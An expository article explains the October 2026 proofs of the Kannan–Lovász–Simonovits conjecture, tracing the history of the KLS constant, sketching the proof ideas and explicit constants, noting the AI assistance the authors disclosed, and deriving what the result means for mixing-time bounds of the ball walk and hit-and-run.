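# What the proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture means for sampling and volume computation

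## What does the KLS conjecture say, and how did it arise from algorithms?

The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture concerns cutting a high-dimensional convex shape in two so that the area of the cut is small relative to the volume of the smaller piece. The conjecture is that curved cuts can make this ratio smaller than the best flat cut does by at most a constant factor, and that the same constant works in every dimension. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits posed it in 1995, in *Isoperimetric Problems for Convex Bodies and a Localization Lemma*, while seeking better bounds on the running time of algorithms that estimate volumes with random walks. Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang proved it in October 2026. At about the same time, Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026), in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, completed a proof from a criterion of Song and Zhang's. The constant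 in the conjecture appears in the running-time bounds of several algorithms. Partial results since 1995 had already improved some of those bounds, so how much the full proof can still improve them depends on the algorithm.

### Drawing a random point from a convex body

A convex body is a bounded, closed set with interior in n-dimensional space that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Balls, cubes and simplices (the n-dimensional relatives of the triangle) are convex bodies, but rings and crescents are not. An algorithm usually has little information about such a body K. *The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits Conjecture* (Lee and Vempala, 2018) describes the standard model, in which the algorithm is given a starting point in K, the radius of a small ball around that point that lies inside K, and the radius of a large ball that contains K. It can also call a membership oracle,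 a subroutine that reports whether a given point lies in K. Each call is a membership query, and an algorithm is more efficient if it makes fewer of them. The algorithm must output a random point whose distribution is close to uniform on K.

In the plane this is easy. One can lay a fine grid over K, list the cells inside and pick one at random, or draw a box around K and pick random points in the box until one lands in K. Both methods become impractical as n grows. A grid with ten divisions along each axis has 10ⁿ cells, which at n = 100 is far too many for any computer to list. The box method fails because K can fill a tiny fraction of the box. A disc fills 79% of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills about one part in 400 of its cube, and a hundred-dimensional ball about two parts in 10⁷⁰.

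Deterministic methods do not help either, at least for the closely related problem of computing volume. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits (1997), in *Random Walks and an O∗(n5) Volume Algorithm for Convex Bodies*, note that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can compute the volume of a convex body from an oracle, and that in certain models none can even approximate it. In 1989 Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan gave the first polynomial-time randomised algorithm for volume, which used a random walk to generate sample points. The simplest such walk is the ball walk. At each step, the walker picks a random point in a small ball around its current position, moves there if the point lies in K, and otherwise stays put. The walker's position becomes uniform on K in the limit. Each step requires a query, so the number of queries depends on how many steps the walk takes to get close to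 uniform.

### Measuring how far the walk still has to go

With a small change, the same walks can also sample from non-uniform distributions. The natural class is the log-concave distributions, whose density is proportional to exp(−V) for a convex function V. A Gaussian is log-concave, with V(x) = |x|²/2, and so is the exponential distribution. The uniform distribution on a convex body is also log-concave, with V equal to zero inside the body and infinity outside. A mixture of two Gaussians far apart is not log-concave, because its density has two peaks.

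Let μ be the target distribution and ν the distribution of the walker after some number of steps. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference |ν(A) − μ(A)| over all sets A. The χ²-divergence is the average, under μ, of (dν/dμ − 1)², where dν/dμ is the ratio of the two densities. Suppose μ is uniform on the unit cube [0,1]ⁿ and ν is uniform on the corner cube [0,½]ⁿ. The total variation distance is then 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and the χ²-divergence is 2ⁿ − 1. In one dimension these are ½ and 1. In twenty dimensions the total variation distance is about 0.999999, close to its maximum of 1, while the χ²-divergence is just over a million. The χ²-divergence can therefore distinguish bad starting distributions from much worse ones even when the total variation distance is close to 1 for both. It is also stricter, because the total variation distance is at most half the square root of the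 χ²-divergence.

The mixing time of a walk is the number of steps after which its distribution is within a chosen error ε of the target, and it depends on the starting distribution. A starting distribution is M-warm if its density is nowhere more than M times the target's density. For example, if the target is uniform on the cube, the uniform distribution on half of the cube is 2-warm. The uniform distribution on the corner cube above is only 2ⁿ-warm, and this bound grows exponentially with the dimension n. A start at a single point has no finite M and is the extreme case of a cold start.

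### How a bottleneck slows a walk

Suppose the shape is a dumbbell, with two large rooms joined by a narrow corridor. A walker in the left room takes a long time to find the corridor. For a rough calculation, suppose we track only which room the walker is in, and that it changes rooms with probability p at each step. If it starts on the left, the total variation distance between its distribution and an even split after t steps is ½(1 − 2p)ᵗ. This distance falls below 0.01 after 18 steps when p = 0.1, but only after about 1,950 steps when p = 0.001.

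The general version of p is the conductance of the walk: the smallest fraction of a region's probability that the walk carries out of the region in one step, over all regions that hold at most half the probability. Lee and Vempala explain that one can bound the conductance of the ball walk from below by a product of two factors. One factor concerns single steps, namely how close two points must be for their next steps to overlap substantially. The other has nothing to do with the walk and depends only on the target distribution. It is the Cheeger constant,

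h(μ) = inf over sets S of μ⁺(∂S) / min{μ(S), 1 − μ(S)}.

Here μ⁺(∂S), the boundary measure of S, is the probability of lying outside S but within distance ε of it, divided by ε, in the limit as ε goes to zero. For a uniform distribution, it is the area of the cut divided by the total volume. If the dumbbell consists of two unit squares joined by a short corridor of width w, a cut across the corridor has boundary measure about w/2 and leaves half the probability on each side, so h is at most about w and approaches zero as the corridor narrows.

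A convex body has no corridors, so a flat cut through it cannot be disproportionately small for the body's width, as the cut through the dumbbell is. But the worst bottleneck may be at a curved cut, and in high dimension there are many curved cuts that nobody can picture. Quanta Magazine's *Statistics Postdoc Tames Decades-Old Geometry Problem* describes the worry that a convex shape might contain "a hidden, twisty sort of dumbbell". A random walk in such a shape would be slow even though no bottleneck was visible.

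### Two forms of the conjecture

In its cut form, the conjecture is that a universal constant c > 0 exists such that, for every log-concave μ in every dimension,

h(μ) ≥ c · (the same ratio, minimised over half-spaces only).

A half-space is optimal for a Gaussian, but not in general. For example, the shortest straight cut that halves an equilateral triangle of side 1 has length 0.707, about 5% longer than a circular arc around one corner, which halves it with length 0.673. According to the conjecture, the best flat cut is worse than the best cut of any shape by at most a fixed factor, regardless of the dimension.

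Flat cuts are easy to handle because they are really one-dimensional. To find the ratio for a half-space, project μ onto the line perpendicular to its boundary. The projection of a log-concave distribution is again log-concave, and for a log-concave distribution on the line with standard deviation σ the best ratio is 1/σ up to constant factors. The cheapest flat cut is therefore across the direction in which μ is widest. Call μ isotropic if it has mean zero and variance one in every direction, so that its covariance matrix is the identity. The cheapest flat cut of an isotropic distribution costs a constant, whatever the dimension, and the conjecture reduces to a claim about one number for each n:

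ψ_n = sup of 1/h(μ) over isotropic log-concave μ in dimension n.

A large ψ_n means bad bottlenecks. The conjecture is that ψ_n ≤ C for a universal constant C.

The Poincaré form replaces sets by functions. The Poincaré constant C_P(μ) is the least number for which

Var_μ(f) ≤ C_P(μ) · ∫ |∇f|² dμ

holds for every (locally Lipschitz) function f. It governs how fast heat evens out under μ: the variance of the temperature decays at a rate of order 1/C_P. A function that is near 0 in one room of a dumbbell and near 1 in the other has a large variance, but its gradient is nonzero only in the corridor, where there is almost no probability. A long, thin corridor therefore makes C_P large. In this form the conjecture is that C_P(μ) ≤ C for every isotropic log-concave μ.

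For log-concave distributions the two forms are equivalent, and the loss in passing between them is small. Kook and Vempala (2025), in *The Localization Method for High-dimensional Inequalities*, give the constants:

1/4 ≤ (1/h(μ)²) / C_P(μ) ≤ 9.

The left-hand inequality, C_P ≤ 4/h², is due to Jeff Cheeger and holds for any distribution. The idea is that a function is a stack of cuts. Let m be a median of f, and let g be the square of f − m where f exceeds m, and zero elsewhere. Each set {g > t} holds at most half the probability, so its boundary measure is at least h times its probability. Summing over all t turns the boundary measures into ∫|∇g| dμ and the probabilities into ∫ g dμ, which gives h ∫ g dμ ≤ ∫ |∇g| dμ. The gradient of g is 2(f − m)∇f, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then yields

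∫ (f − m)² dμ ≤ (4/h²) ∫ |∇f|² dμ,

with both integrals over the region where f > m. The same argument works where f < m, and adding the two inequalities bounds the variance.

The right-hand inequality, from Peter Buser and Michel Ledoux, needs log-concavity. Suppose we start with the uniform distribution on the interval [−1,1] and lower its density by a factor of 1,000 on a gap of width 0.001 in the middle. A cut in the gap has very small boundary measure, so h drops to about 0.001. But the gap is so short that heat still crosses it easily, and C_P only rises from 0.41 to about 0.86. A log-concave density cannot dip and rise again. Ledoux proved the inequality by tracking heat as it spreads from a set S. When μ is log-concave, the amount that has left S by time t is at most about √t times the boundary measure of S. The Poincaré inequality guarantees that a fixed fraction of the heat has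 left by time C_P, so the boundary measure must be at least a constant times μ(S)/√C_P.

So ψ_n² and the worst Poincaré constant of isotropic log-concave distributions agree up to constant factors. Bizeul and colleagues add a third equivalent statement, about concentration: if the values of f at any two points differ by at most the distance between the points, then f differs from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−ct).

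### A cube and a long box

The isotropic cube is [−√3, √3]ⁿ, since a uniform variable on an interval of length 2√3 has variance one. A cut through the centre perpendicular to an axis has boundary measure 1/(2√3) and leaves half the probability on each side, so the ratio is 1/√3, or 0.58, whatever the dimension. A cut through the centre perpendicular to a long diagonal has a larger ratio, close to 0.80 in high dimension, because the projection onto the diagonal is nearly Gaussian. Lee and Vempala note that for the cube a half-space is optimal even when curved cuts are allowed, so h = 0.58 in every dimension. The Poincaré constant is 12/π², or 1.22, also for all n.

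Stretching the cube by a factor L along its first axis gives a long box whose middle cut has ratio 1/(√3·L). For L = 100, the ratio is 0.0058 and the Poincaré constant rises to about 12,000. This happens only because the box is long, and a walker taking short steps needs time proportional to L² to get from one end to the other. So no positive lower bound on h holds for all convex bodies without rescaling. Here the variance along the first axis is L², and dividing the first coordinate by L restores the cube.

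For a general log-concave μ, the right yardstick is therefore the largest variance in any direction, which is the norm ‖Cov(μ)‖ of the covariance matrix (its largest eigenvalue). The general form of the conjecture is

‖Cov(μ)‖ ≤ C_P(μ) ≤ C · ‖Cov(μ)‖.

The lower bound follows from the linear function f(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩, where θ is a unit vector in the direction of greatest variance. This function has variance ‖Cov(μ)‖, and its gradient has length one. Kook and Vempala derive the upper bound from the isotropic case by a change of variables. If X is drawn from μ, then Y = Cov(μ)^(−1/2)(X − mean) is isotropic, so the isotropic inequality applies to f as a function of Y. The change of variables multiplies the squared gradient by at most ‖Cov(μ)‖. Together, the two bounds show that linear functions are the worst test functions, up to a constant.

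This is also why so many sampling algorithms begin by changing coordinates to make the body nearly isotropic, a step called rounding. Without rounding, the conjecture still gives a bound, but one that grows with the length of the box.

### How the question came up

Before 1995, the known bounds used the diameter. According to Kannan and colleagues, Dyer, Frieze and Kannan linked volume algorithms to cuts of convex bodies in 1989, and several authors then worked up to the estimate h(K) ≥ 2/d for a body K of diameter d. This is the best possible bound in terms of the diameter, because a very thin, long cylinder attains it. An analogous inequality for the Poincaré constant, C_P ≤ d²/π², goes back to Lawrence Payne and Hans Weinberger.

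The volume algorithms, however, first bring the body into a round position, so they do not work with thin cylinders. For round bodies the diameter is misleading, since it depends on the most extreme points and not on where most of the volume lies. The isotropic cube has squared diameter 12n, so the Payne–Weinberger bound is too large by a factor of n. The isotropic simplex has squared diameter of order n², as Bizeul and colleagues point out, although nearly all of its volume lies within a distance of order √n from its centre.

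The main theorem of the 1995 paper puts the average distance from the centre of gravity, M₁(K), in place of the diameter. Up to a factor of two that comes from a slightly different definition of the ratio, it is

h(K) ≥ ln 2 / M₁(K).

In an isotropic body, M₁ is at most √n, so ψ_n is at most of order √n. Quanta Magazine illustrates this bound with a hundred dimensions, where the best flat cut exposes at most about ten times as much surface as the best cut of any shape.

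The proof uses Lovász and Simonovits's localization lemma, which reduces an n-dimensional inequality to a one-dimensional one. Suppose the inequality fails, and express the failure as a pair of functions on ℝⁿ whose integrals are both positive. Choose a half-space that contains exactly half the integral of one function. The other function has a positive integral on the half-space or its complement, so keep a side where it does. Repeating this with suitably chosen half-spaces leaves, in the limit, a "needle", which is a line segment with a weight ℓ(t)ⁿ⁻¹, where ℓ is a linear function. With some care in taking limits, both integrals are still positive on the needle. But there the inequality involves only functions of one variable and can be proved by calculus, which gives a contradiction.

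Kannan and colleagues had reason to think that √n was not the right answer. They proved the upper bound h(K) ≤ 10/√α(K), again for their version of the ratio, where α(K) is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. They conjectured that this bound is always correct up to a constant, which they observed is equivalent to saying that some hyperplane cut is always within a constant factor of the best cut. They also proved another lower bound, in terms of the longest segments in K with a given midpoint. It gives the conjectured constant order for the isotropic ball, but only the trivial 1/n for the isotropic simplex. Neither of their lower bounds gives the conjectured order for every body, and nothing in the 1995 paper comes close to a proof. The evidence was that the conjecture held for a handful of well-understood shapes and that flat cuts provided no counterexample.

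Losing a factor of √n in the Cheeger constant h, rather than a constant factor, multiplies the bound on the algorithms' number of steps by n. This is because the conductance depends on h, and the standard upper bound on the mixing time contains the inverse square of the conductance.

### A warning about symbols

Papers define the KLS constant in two ways, one the reciprocal of the other. In the 1995 paper, ψ(K) is the isoperimetric ratio, so a large value is good. Lee and Vempala's 2018 survey and *Randomstrasse101*, by Bandeira, Dmitriev and colleagues (2026), follow this convention. Lee and Vempala's *Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Conjecture* (2016) uses ψ for the reciprocal, as does *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026). The reciprocal is the ψ_n defined above. The same theorem can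 thus appear as ψ ≥ c·n^(−1/4) in one paper and as ψ ≤ C·n^(1/4) in another, and a mixing bound of n²/ψ² in the 2018 survey becomes n²ψ_n² in the reciprocal convention.

"Isotropic" also has two meanings. For convex bodies, many geometers fix the volume at one and require the variance to equal the same number, L_K², in every direction (e.g. Eskenazis, Giannopoulos and Tziotziou, 2026, *Functional perimeter and the dimensional Brunn-Minkowski inequality for log-concave measures*). The isotropic cube is then the unit cube, with variance 1/12. Klartag and Lehec settled Bourgain's slicing problem, so L_K is now known to lie between two universal constants. The two versions of a body therefore differ only by a bounded rescaling.

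## What was proved in October 2026, and how large is the constant?

The 1995 bound on ψ_n, of order √n, was not improved for sixteen years. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan trace the improvements that followed. In 2007 Sergey Bobkov showed how to bound ψ_n by the fluctuations in the length of a random point, and in 2011 Olivier Guédon and Emanuel Milman bounded those fluctuations tightly enough to reduce the exponent of n from 1/2 to 5/12. In 2013 Ronen Eldan introduced stochastic localization, which most later proofs use. It multiplies the density of μ by a random Gaussian factor that narrows with time. At every time, the reweighted distributions average to μ, and each satisfies a good Poincaré inequality because the Gaussian factor adds curvature. The difficult step is deducing a Poincaré inequality for μ itself, which requires controlling how the covariance matrix changes over time.

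Lee and Vempala used this method to reach n^(1/4). Chen (2020), in *An Almost Constant Lower Bound of the Isoperimetric Coefficient*, obtained a bound that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Bo'az Klartag and Joseph Lehec lowered it to a power of log n in 2022, and Klartag reached √(log n) a year later. In July 2026 Letwin (2026), in *The KLS Constant is O(log^{1/4} n)*, lowered this to (log n)^(1/4). Song and Zhang (2026), in *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant*, then removed the dependence on n. The table leaves out constant factors, and all logarithms are natural. Its 2023 entry for Lehec is a personal communication, according to the reference page *The KLS (Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits) constant for log-concave measures*.

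| Date | Who proved it | Bound on ψ_n | Same bound for C_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits | n^(1/2) | n |
| 2011 | Guédon and Milman, using Bobkov | n^(5/12) | n^(5/6) |
| 2013 | Eldan, using Guédon and Milman | n^(1/3) · (log n)^(1/2) | n^(2/3) · log n |
| 2016 | Lee and Vempala | n^(1/4) | n^(1/2) |
| 2020 | Chen | exp(C √(log n) · log log n), which is n^o(1) | n^o(1) |
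| 2022 | Klartag and Lehec | (log n)^5 | (log n)^10 |
| 2022 | Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala | (log n)^3.2226 | (log n)^6.4452 |
| 2023 | Lehec | (log n)^3.082 | (log n)^6.164 |
| 2023 | Klartag | (log n)^(1/2) | log n |
| July 2026 | Letwin | (log n)^(1/4) | (log n)^(1/2) |
| 1 October 2026 | Song and Zhang, version 1 | 4^(log* n) | 16^(log* n) |
| 4 October 2026 | Song and Zhang, version 2; Bizeul and colleagues | 1 | 1 |

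Each row improves on the one above it only when n is large enough, which can mean very large. If every unspecified constant equals one, then at n = 1,000,000 the 1995 bound on ψ_n is 1,000, Lee and Vempala's is 32, Chen's is about 17,000, and the first polylogarithmic bound is about 500,000. That polylogarithmic bound, (log n)^5, stays above Lee and Vempala's n^(1/4) until n reaches about 10³⁹.

### The October papers

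Song and Zhang posted their first version on 1 October. It contained the bound

ψ_n ≤ C · 4^(log*(n+2)),

where log* x is the number of times one has to take the logarithm, starting from x, before the result is at most one. Starting from a million, the successive logarithms are 13.8, 2.63 and 0.97, so log* of a million is 3. It rises to 4 when x passes about 3.8 million, and to 5 only when x has about 1.66 million digits. For any dimension in which anyone will run an algorithm, the factor 4^(log*(n+2)) is therefore at most 256. But it still tends to infinity with n, so the first version fell just short of the conjecture.

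The 140-page second version followed on 4 October and proved that ψ_n ≤ C. On the same day, Bizeul and colleagues posted a separate 32-page proof. They proved a criterion from Song and Zhang's first version and showed that every isotropic log-concave distribution meets it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan were finishing another proof when the first version appeared. Their proof, also released in October, gives the explicit bound C_P(μ) ≤ 25 for every isotropic log-concave μ in every dimension. Zhang, a senior researcher at Microsoft, announced the solution on 21 October in Microsoft Research's *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics* (2026).

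### From quadratic functions to all functions

For linear functions on an isotropic distribution, the Poincaré inequality holds with constant 1. Letwin proved that it holds with constant 2 for every quadratic form f(x) = ⟨Mx, x⟩, in every dimension. This bounds third moments. Fix a unit vector θ and let M be the matrix with entries E[⟨X, θ⟩ X_i X_j]. The sum of the squared entries of M, written |M|², equals the covariance of ⟨X, θ⟩ and ⟨MX, X⟩. The variance of ⟨X, θ⟩ is 1, and by Letwin's inequality the variance of ⟨MX, X⟩ is at most 8|M|². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |M|² ≤ √8 · |M|, so |M| ≤ √8. To extend this to arbitrary functions, Letwin used an inequality of Klartag's, which introduces a factor of √(log n) into the bound on C_P. Song and Zhang avoided most of this factor in their first version by using polynomials of higher degree.

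They used exponential tilts. For a vector z, let μ_z be the distribution obtained by multiplying the density of μ by e^⟨z,x⟩ and rescaling so that the total probability is one. This shifts probability in the direction of z. (If μ is a standard Gaussian, μ_z is the same Gaussian centred at z.) For a function f, let F(z) be its average under μ_z, and let T_d f be the d-th Taylor coefficient of F at z = 0, meaning the array of all its d-th derivatives divided by d!. Bizeul and colleagues state the criterion as follows, for a smooth log-concave μ with mean zero and variance at most one in every direction:

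if |T_d f| ≤ R^d · (∫ f² dμ)^(1/2) for every f and every d ≥ 1, then C_P(μ) ≤ C · R².

Here R is at least 1 and C is universal. If R does not depend on the dimension, neither does the bound on C_P.

The proof of the criterion starts from a function f of mean zero and variance one for which the Poincaré inequality is an equality. Its mean squared gradient, or energy, is λ = 1/C_P, and the aim is to show that λ cannot be too small. Starting with f, each round of the proof subtracts the mean from the function's gradient, solves a differential equation (Poisson's equation for μ) with the result as its source, and passes the solution to the next round. With the right scaling, each round lowers the energy by exactly the squared length of the mean gradient. The energy tends to zero, so after finitely many rounds the losses add up to more than λ/2. Each loss is also, up to a factor, the square of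 a first Taylor coefficient of a tilted average.

The proof uses curvature at this point. Because V is convex, an identity due to Salomon Bochner limits how far from symmetric the arrays in successive rounds can be. Near-symmetry gives a bound on a squared coefficient of order d by one of order 2d times a factor of order λ^d, plus a small error. If λR² were below a certain universal constant, repeatedly doubling d would keep the total loss below λ/2, which is a contradiction. According to Bizeul and colleagues, the curvature comparison is the only step in this part of the proof that makes substantial use of log-concavity.

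The remaining step is to find an R that works in every dimension. Bizeul and colleagues do this through cumulants, which are the derivatives at z = 0 of log ∫ e^⟨z,x⟩ dμ. The first three are the mean, the covariance matrix and the array of third central moments. Letwin's inequality bounds the third cumulant. Under stochastic localization, the random change in the cumulant of order m involves the one of order m + 1, so a bound at one order can be used to derive a bound at the next. This shows that the m-th cumulant, with one argument fixed at a unit vector, has norm at most K^((m−1)/2) · (m−1)! for a universal constant K. The factorial is necessary because the m-th cumulant of the exponential distribution with density e^(−x) is (m−1)!. Finally, a construction they call suspension uses independent copies of μ to build a log-concave distribution in a higher dimension. The derivatives of F are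 among the new distribution's cumulants, so the cumulant bound gives the estimate that the criterion requires.

### Where the number 25 comes from

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also work with derivatives of tilted averages and a curvature comparison, but their argument contains no random process. Write the gradient of f as b + v, where b is its mean. The constant part b is the gradient of the linear function ⟨b, x⟩, whose standard deviation is |b| because μ is isotropic. Let J be the operation that recovers a mean-zero function from its gradient, for gradients that average to zero, and let ‖J‖ be the largest factor by which J can increase the root-mean-square size. Then

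√Var(f) ≤ |b| + ‖J‖ · ‖v‖ ≤ √(1 + ‖J‖²) · ‖∇f‖,

and therefore C_P ≤ 1 + ‖J‖². They extend J to arrays with any number of indices and show that ‖J‖² ≤ 24.

To do so, they first integrate a constant repeatedly, subtracting the mean each time. In one dimension this produces 1, x, (x² − 1)/2, (x³ − 3x − E X³)/6 and so on, the Appell polynomials of μ. They prove that from the third degree on, the bound on the squared size of these polynomials grows by a factor of 22.3 per degree. The curvature comparison extends this control to gradients that do not come from polynomials. If ‖J‖² were greater than 24, there would be a sequence of fields whose squared sizes grew by factors that increased without limit. But no such factor can exceed ‖J‖², which is finite for the smoothed distributions the proof starts with. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan note that they did not fully optimise the constant,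 so the same method may well give a number below 25.

### How the authors used AI

Letwin's disclosure concerns the July bound. Letwin had noticed a way to write the third moments of μ in terms of the third derivatives of an associated convex function. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro then drew attention to a special case of what became the key estimate, and Letwin saw that the proof of that case worked for all symmetric matrices. The model also wrote the regularity arguments in the appendix.

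AI did much more of the work in the proof by Bizeul and colleagues. They write that ChatGPT found most of the proofs and mathematical ideas, and that they mostly worked on understanding the proofs and improving the exposition. The main exception they name is suspension, which was their idea. They open their introduction by remarking that the conjecture "poses little challenge for contemporary AI tools", given how much mathematicians have learned about convex bodies in recent decades.

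Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe long exchanges with several AI models. They proposed proving the polynomial bounds by maximising jointly over the distribution and the test function, and AI helped turn this into an induction. They suggested the decomposition behind the curvature comparison, and AI helped develop the estimate. They also suggested organising repeated integration through recursive estimates, and AI proposed using the Appell polynomials for this. They say they verified all the arguments themselves.

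### Why the constant cannot fall below 4

The exponential distribution, with density e^(−x) for x > 0, is log-concave and has variance one. (Shifting it to have mean zero does not affect what follows.) Take f(x) = e^(ax) with 0 < a < ½. Then

Var(f) = 1/(1 − 2a) − 1/(1 − a)² = a² / ((1 − 2a)(1 − a)²),

∫ (f′)² dμ = a² / (1 − 2a),

and the ratio of the two is 1/(1 − a)². It is 1.78 at a = 0.25 and 3.84 at a = 0.49, and it tends to 4 as a approaches ½. So the Poincaré constant of the exponential distribution is at least 4.

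It is also at most 4. Let g = f − f(0). Integration by parts gives ∫ g² e^(−x) dx = 2 ∫ g g′ e^(−x) dx, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives ∫ g² dμ ≤ 4 ∫ (g′)² dμ. The integral ∫ g² dμ is at least the variance of f. The example extends to n dimensions if we add n − 1 independent coordinates, say Gaussian, and let f depend only on the first coordinate. The best universal bound on C_P therefore lies between 4 and 25.

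The corresponding range for ψ_n is narrower. Letwin cites Nicolò De Ponti and Andrea Mondino's sharp form of the Buser–Ledoux inequality, ψ² ≤ π · C_P. Since C_P ≤ 25, ψ_n is at most √(25π), or about 8.9. *The KLS (Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits) constant for log-concave measures* lists the Gaussian's value, 1.25, as a lower bound. The isotropic cube gives a stronger lower bound of 1.73, because its Cheeger constant is 1/√3. A cut of any shape through an isotropic log-concave distribution therefore has a ratio of at least 0.11, compared with 0.58 for the best cut of the cube.

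### What an explicit constant does for an algorithm

Anyone who runs a random walk has to decide when to stop it. In August 2026 Kook and Vempala proved a bound for hit-and-run, a walk that picks a random line through the current point and moves to a random point of K on that line. If K contains a unit ball and the starting distribution has χ²-divergence M from uniform, the walk brings the divergence down to ε in

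O(n² · C_P · log(M/ε)) steps.

The Poincaré constant C_P multiplies the whole bound, so the bound cannot be turned into a number of steps if C_P is only known to be at most some unspecified universal constant. For an isotropic body, C_P ≤ 25 bounds this factor explicitly, but the O(·) still contains another constant that would have to be worked out.

Under heat flow for μ, in its standard normalisation, the χ²-divergence at time t is at most e^(−2t/C_P) times its initial value, with no other constant to determine. A time of 9.2 · C_P is enough to reduce the divergence from a million to 0.01. This time is 230 for C_P = 25 and would be 37 for C_P = 4. A better universal constant could shorten the guaranteed time by a factor of at most 6.25. The true value of C_P can be smaller still for particular distributions, such as the isotropic cube, where it is 1.22.

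In numbers, the orders of growth for C_P in Klartag's bound, Letwin's bound and the final theorem are:

| Dimension n | log n (Klartag, 2023) | (log n)^(1/2) (Letwin, July 2026) | 1 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3.7 | 1 |

The theorems change only the number of steps that can be proved sufficient. The Poincaré constant of a given body has not changed, and a walk on that body converges as quickly as it did before. The improvements in a million dimensions, by a factor of 13.8 between 2023 and October 2026 and by a factor of 3.7 since July, are therefore in the proven bound and not in the speed of sampling.

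The table compares guarantees without the constant that multiplies each entry. Letwin's July bound, C_P ≤ C√(log n), holds for all n ≥ 2. Since the worst C_P is at least 4 in every dimension, C must be at least 4/√(log 2), or about 4.8. If C were exactly 4.8, the July bound at n = 1,000,000 would be 17.9, which is smaller than the October bound of 25, and it would stay smaller until n reached about 6 × 10¹¹. Letwin does not give a value for C, so the published bounds don't determine the dimension at which the October bound becomes the smaller one.

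## How does the proof bound the mixing time of the ball walk?

At each step, the ball walk draws a proposed point from a ball around the current point. The ball's radius δ is the walk's only parameter. The walker moves to the proposed point if it lies in the convex body K and otherwise stays put, so each step uses one query. For any two points x and y of K, a step from x to y has the same probability density as a step from y to x, so a uniformly distributed walker stays uniformly distributed. Proofs often use a lazy version, in which the walker skips each step with probability 1/2. This stops the distribution from oscillating but roughly doubles the number of steps.

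Kannan and colleagues give two reasons why the walk needs many steps. It must reach the distant parts of K, which is faster with a large δ, and it can get stuck in corners, which is less likely with a small δ. The KLS conjecture concerns only the time needed to reach the distant parts, so we can leave the corners aside at first.

### From overlapping steps to a bound on conductance

Let μ be the uniform distribution on K, and let S be a region with probability μ(S) = p ≤ ½. Let Q be the probability that a walker distributed according to μ is in S and leaves it at the next step. The conductance φ is the smallest value of Q/p over all such regions S. *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (Ruizhe Zhang, 2026) sets out the standard way to bound φ for hit-and-run. The version below is for the ball walk, with rough constants.

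If two points u and v are a distance t apart, the balls of radius δ around them share a fraction of their volume equal to the probability that the first coordinate of a random point in the unit ball exceeds t/(2δ) in absolute value. In high dimension that coordinate is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n. The overlap is about 62% at t = δ/√n, but less than one part in 10⁶⁰ at t = δ when n = 1,000. So two points have similar next steps only if they are within about δ/√n of each other, which is much less than the length of a step.

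Suppose at least three quarters of each ball lies in K. Then at least 62% − 25% = 37% of each ball is both inside K and shared with the other ball. If u is in S and v is not, a walker at u leaves S by moving to a point of this shared part outside S, and a walker at v enters S by moving to a point of it inside S. The two crossing probabilities therefore add up to at least 0.37, so at least one exceeds 1/6.

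Let S₁ be the set of points in S from which the walk leaves S with probability below 1/6, and let S₂ be the set of points outside S from which it enters S with probability below 1/6. By the argument above, S₁ and S₂ are at least δ/√n apart. We call the rest of K the gap. From every point of the gap, the walk crosses with probability at least 1/6. It crosses equally often in both directions, so the gap has probability at most 12Q.

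The KLS theorem shows that the gap cannot be too small. Let S₁ grow outwards at unit speed until it reaches S₂. At every moment, the grown set and its complement each hold at least as much probability as the smaller of S₁ and S₂. The boundary measure of the grown set is therefore at least h(μ) times this amount, and for an isotropic body h(μ) ≥ 1/ψ_n. If Q is less than p/12, then S₁ and S₂ each hold at least p/2. Adding up the growth over a distance of δ/√n gives

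12Q ≥ μ(gap) ≥ (δ/√n) · (1/ψ_n) · (p/2), and hence φ ≥ δ / (24 √n ψ_n).

If Q is at least p/12, the same bound on φ holds trivially.

It remains to turn conductance into time. Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair found the necessary inequality for finite Markov chains, and Lovász and Simonovits extended it to arbitrary ones in *Random Walks in a Convex Body and an Improved Volume Algorithm*. In the form that Lee and Vempala give, the total variation distance from μ after t steps from an M-warm start is at most

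√M · (1 − φ²/2)ᵗ.

So (2/φ²) · log(√M/ε) steps are enough to bring the distance to the stationary distribution below ε. With the bound on φ, this is of order (nψ_n²/δ²) · log(√M/ε).

### Why the steps have to be short

So far the bound improves as δ grows, but the assumption that most of the ball around a typical point lies in K limits how large δ can be. If K contains a unit ball, a proposal from a uniformly random point of K stays inside with probability at least 1 − δ√n/2, a bound that Kook, Vempala and Zhang (2024) quote in *In-and-Out* from the 1997 volume paper. With δ = 1/√n, this probability is at least 1/2.

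Much longer steps usually fail. In the isotropic cube, a proposal from a random point succeeds with probability about e^(−0.23·δ√n). In 1,000 dimensions, this is 79% for δ = 1/√n, which is about 0.03, but only 7 in 10,000 for δ = 1. Although the cube's sides have length 3.46, a step of length 1 usually fails because it has a component in each of the 1,000 directions, and any one of them can take the walker outside the cube.

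With δ of order 1/√n, the conductance is at least of order 1/(nψ_n), and the mixing time from a warm start is at most of order

n² ψ_n²,

up to logarithms. *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS* (2020) gives the same rate.

This assumes that K is isotropic, in which case it always contains a unit ball. If K contains a unit ball but is not isotropic, the lower bound on h(μ) is smaller by a factor of √‖Cov(μ)‖, and the mixing bound becomes

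n² · ‖Cov(μ)‖ · ψ_n²,

as Kook and Vempala (2026), in *Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run*, state it. Now that ψ_n is bounded, this is of order n²‖Cov(μ)‖.

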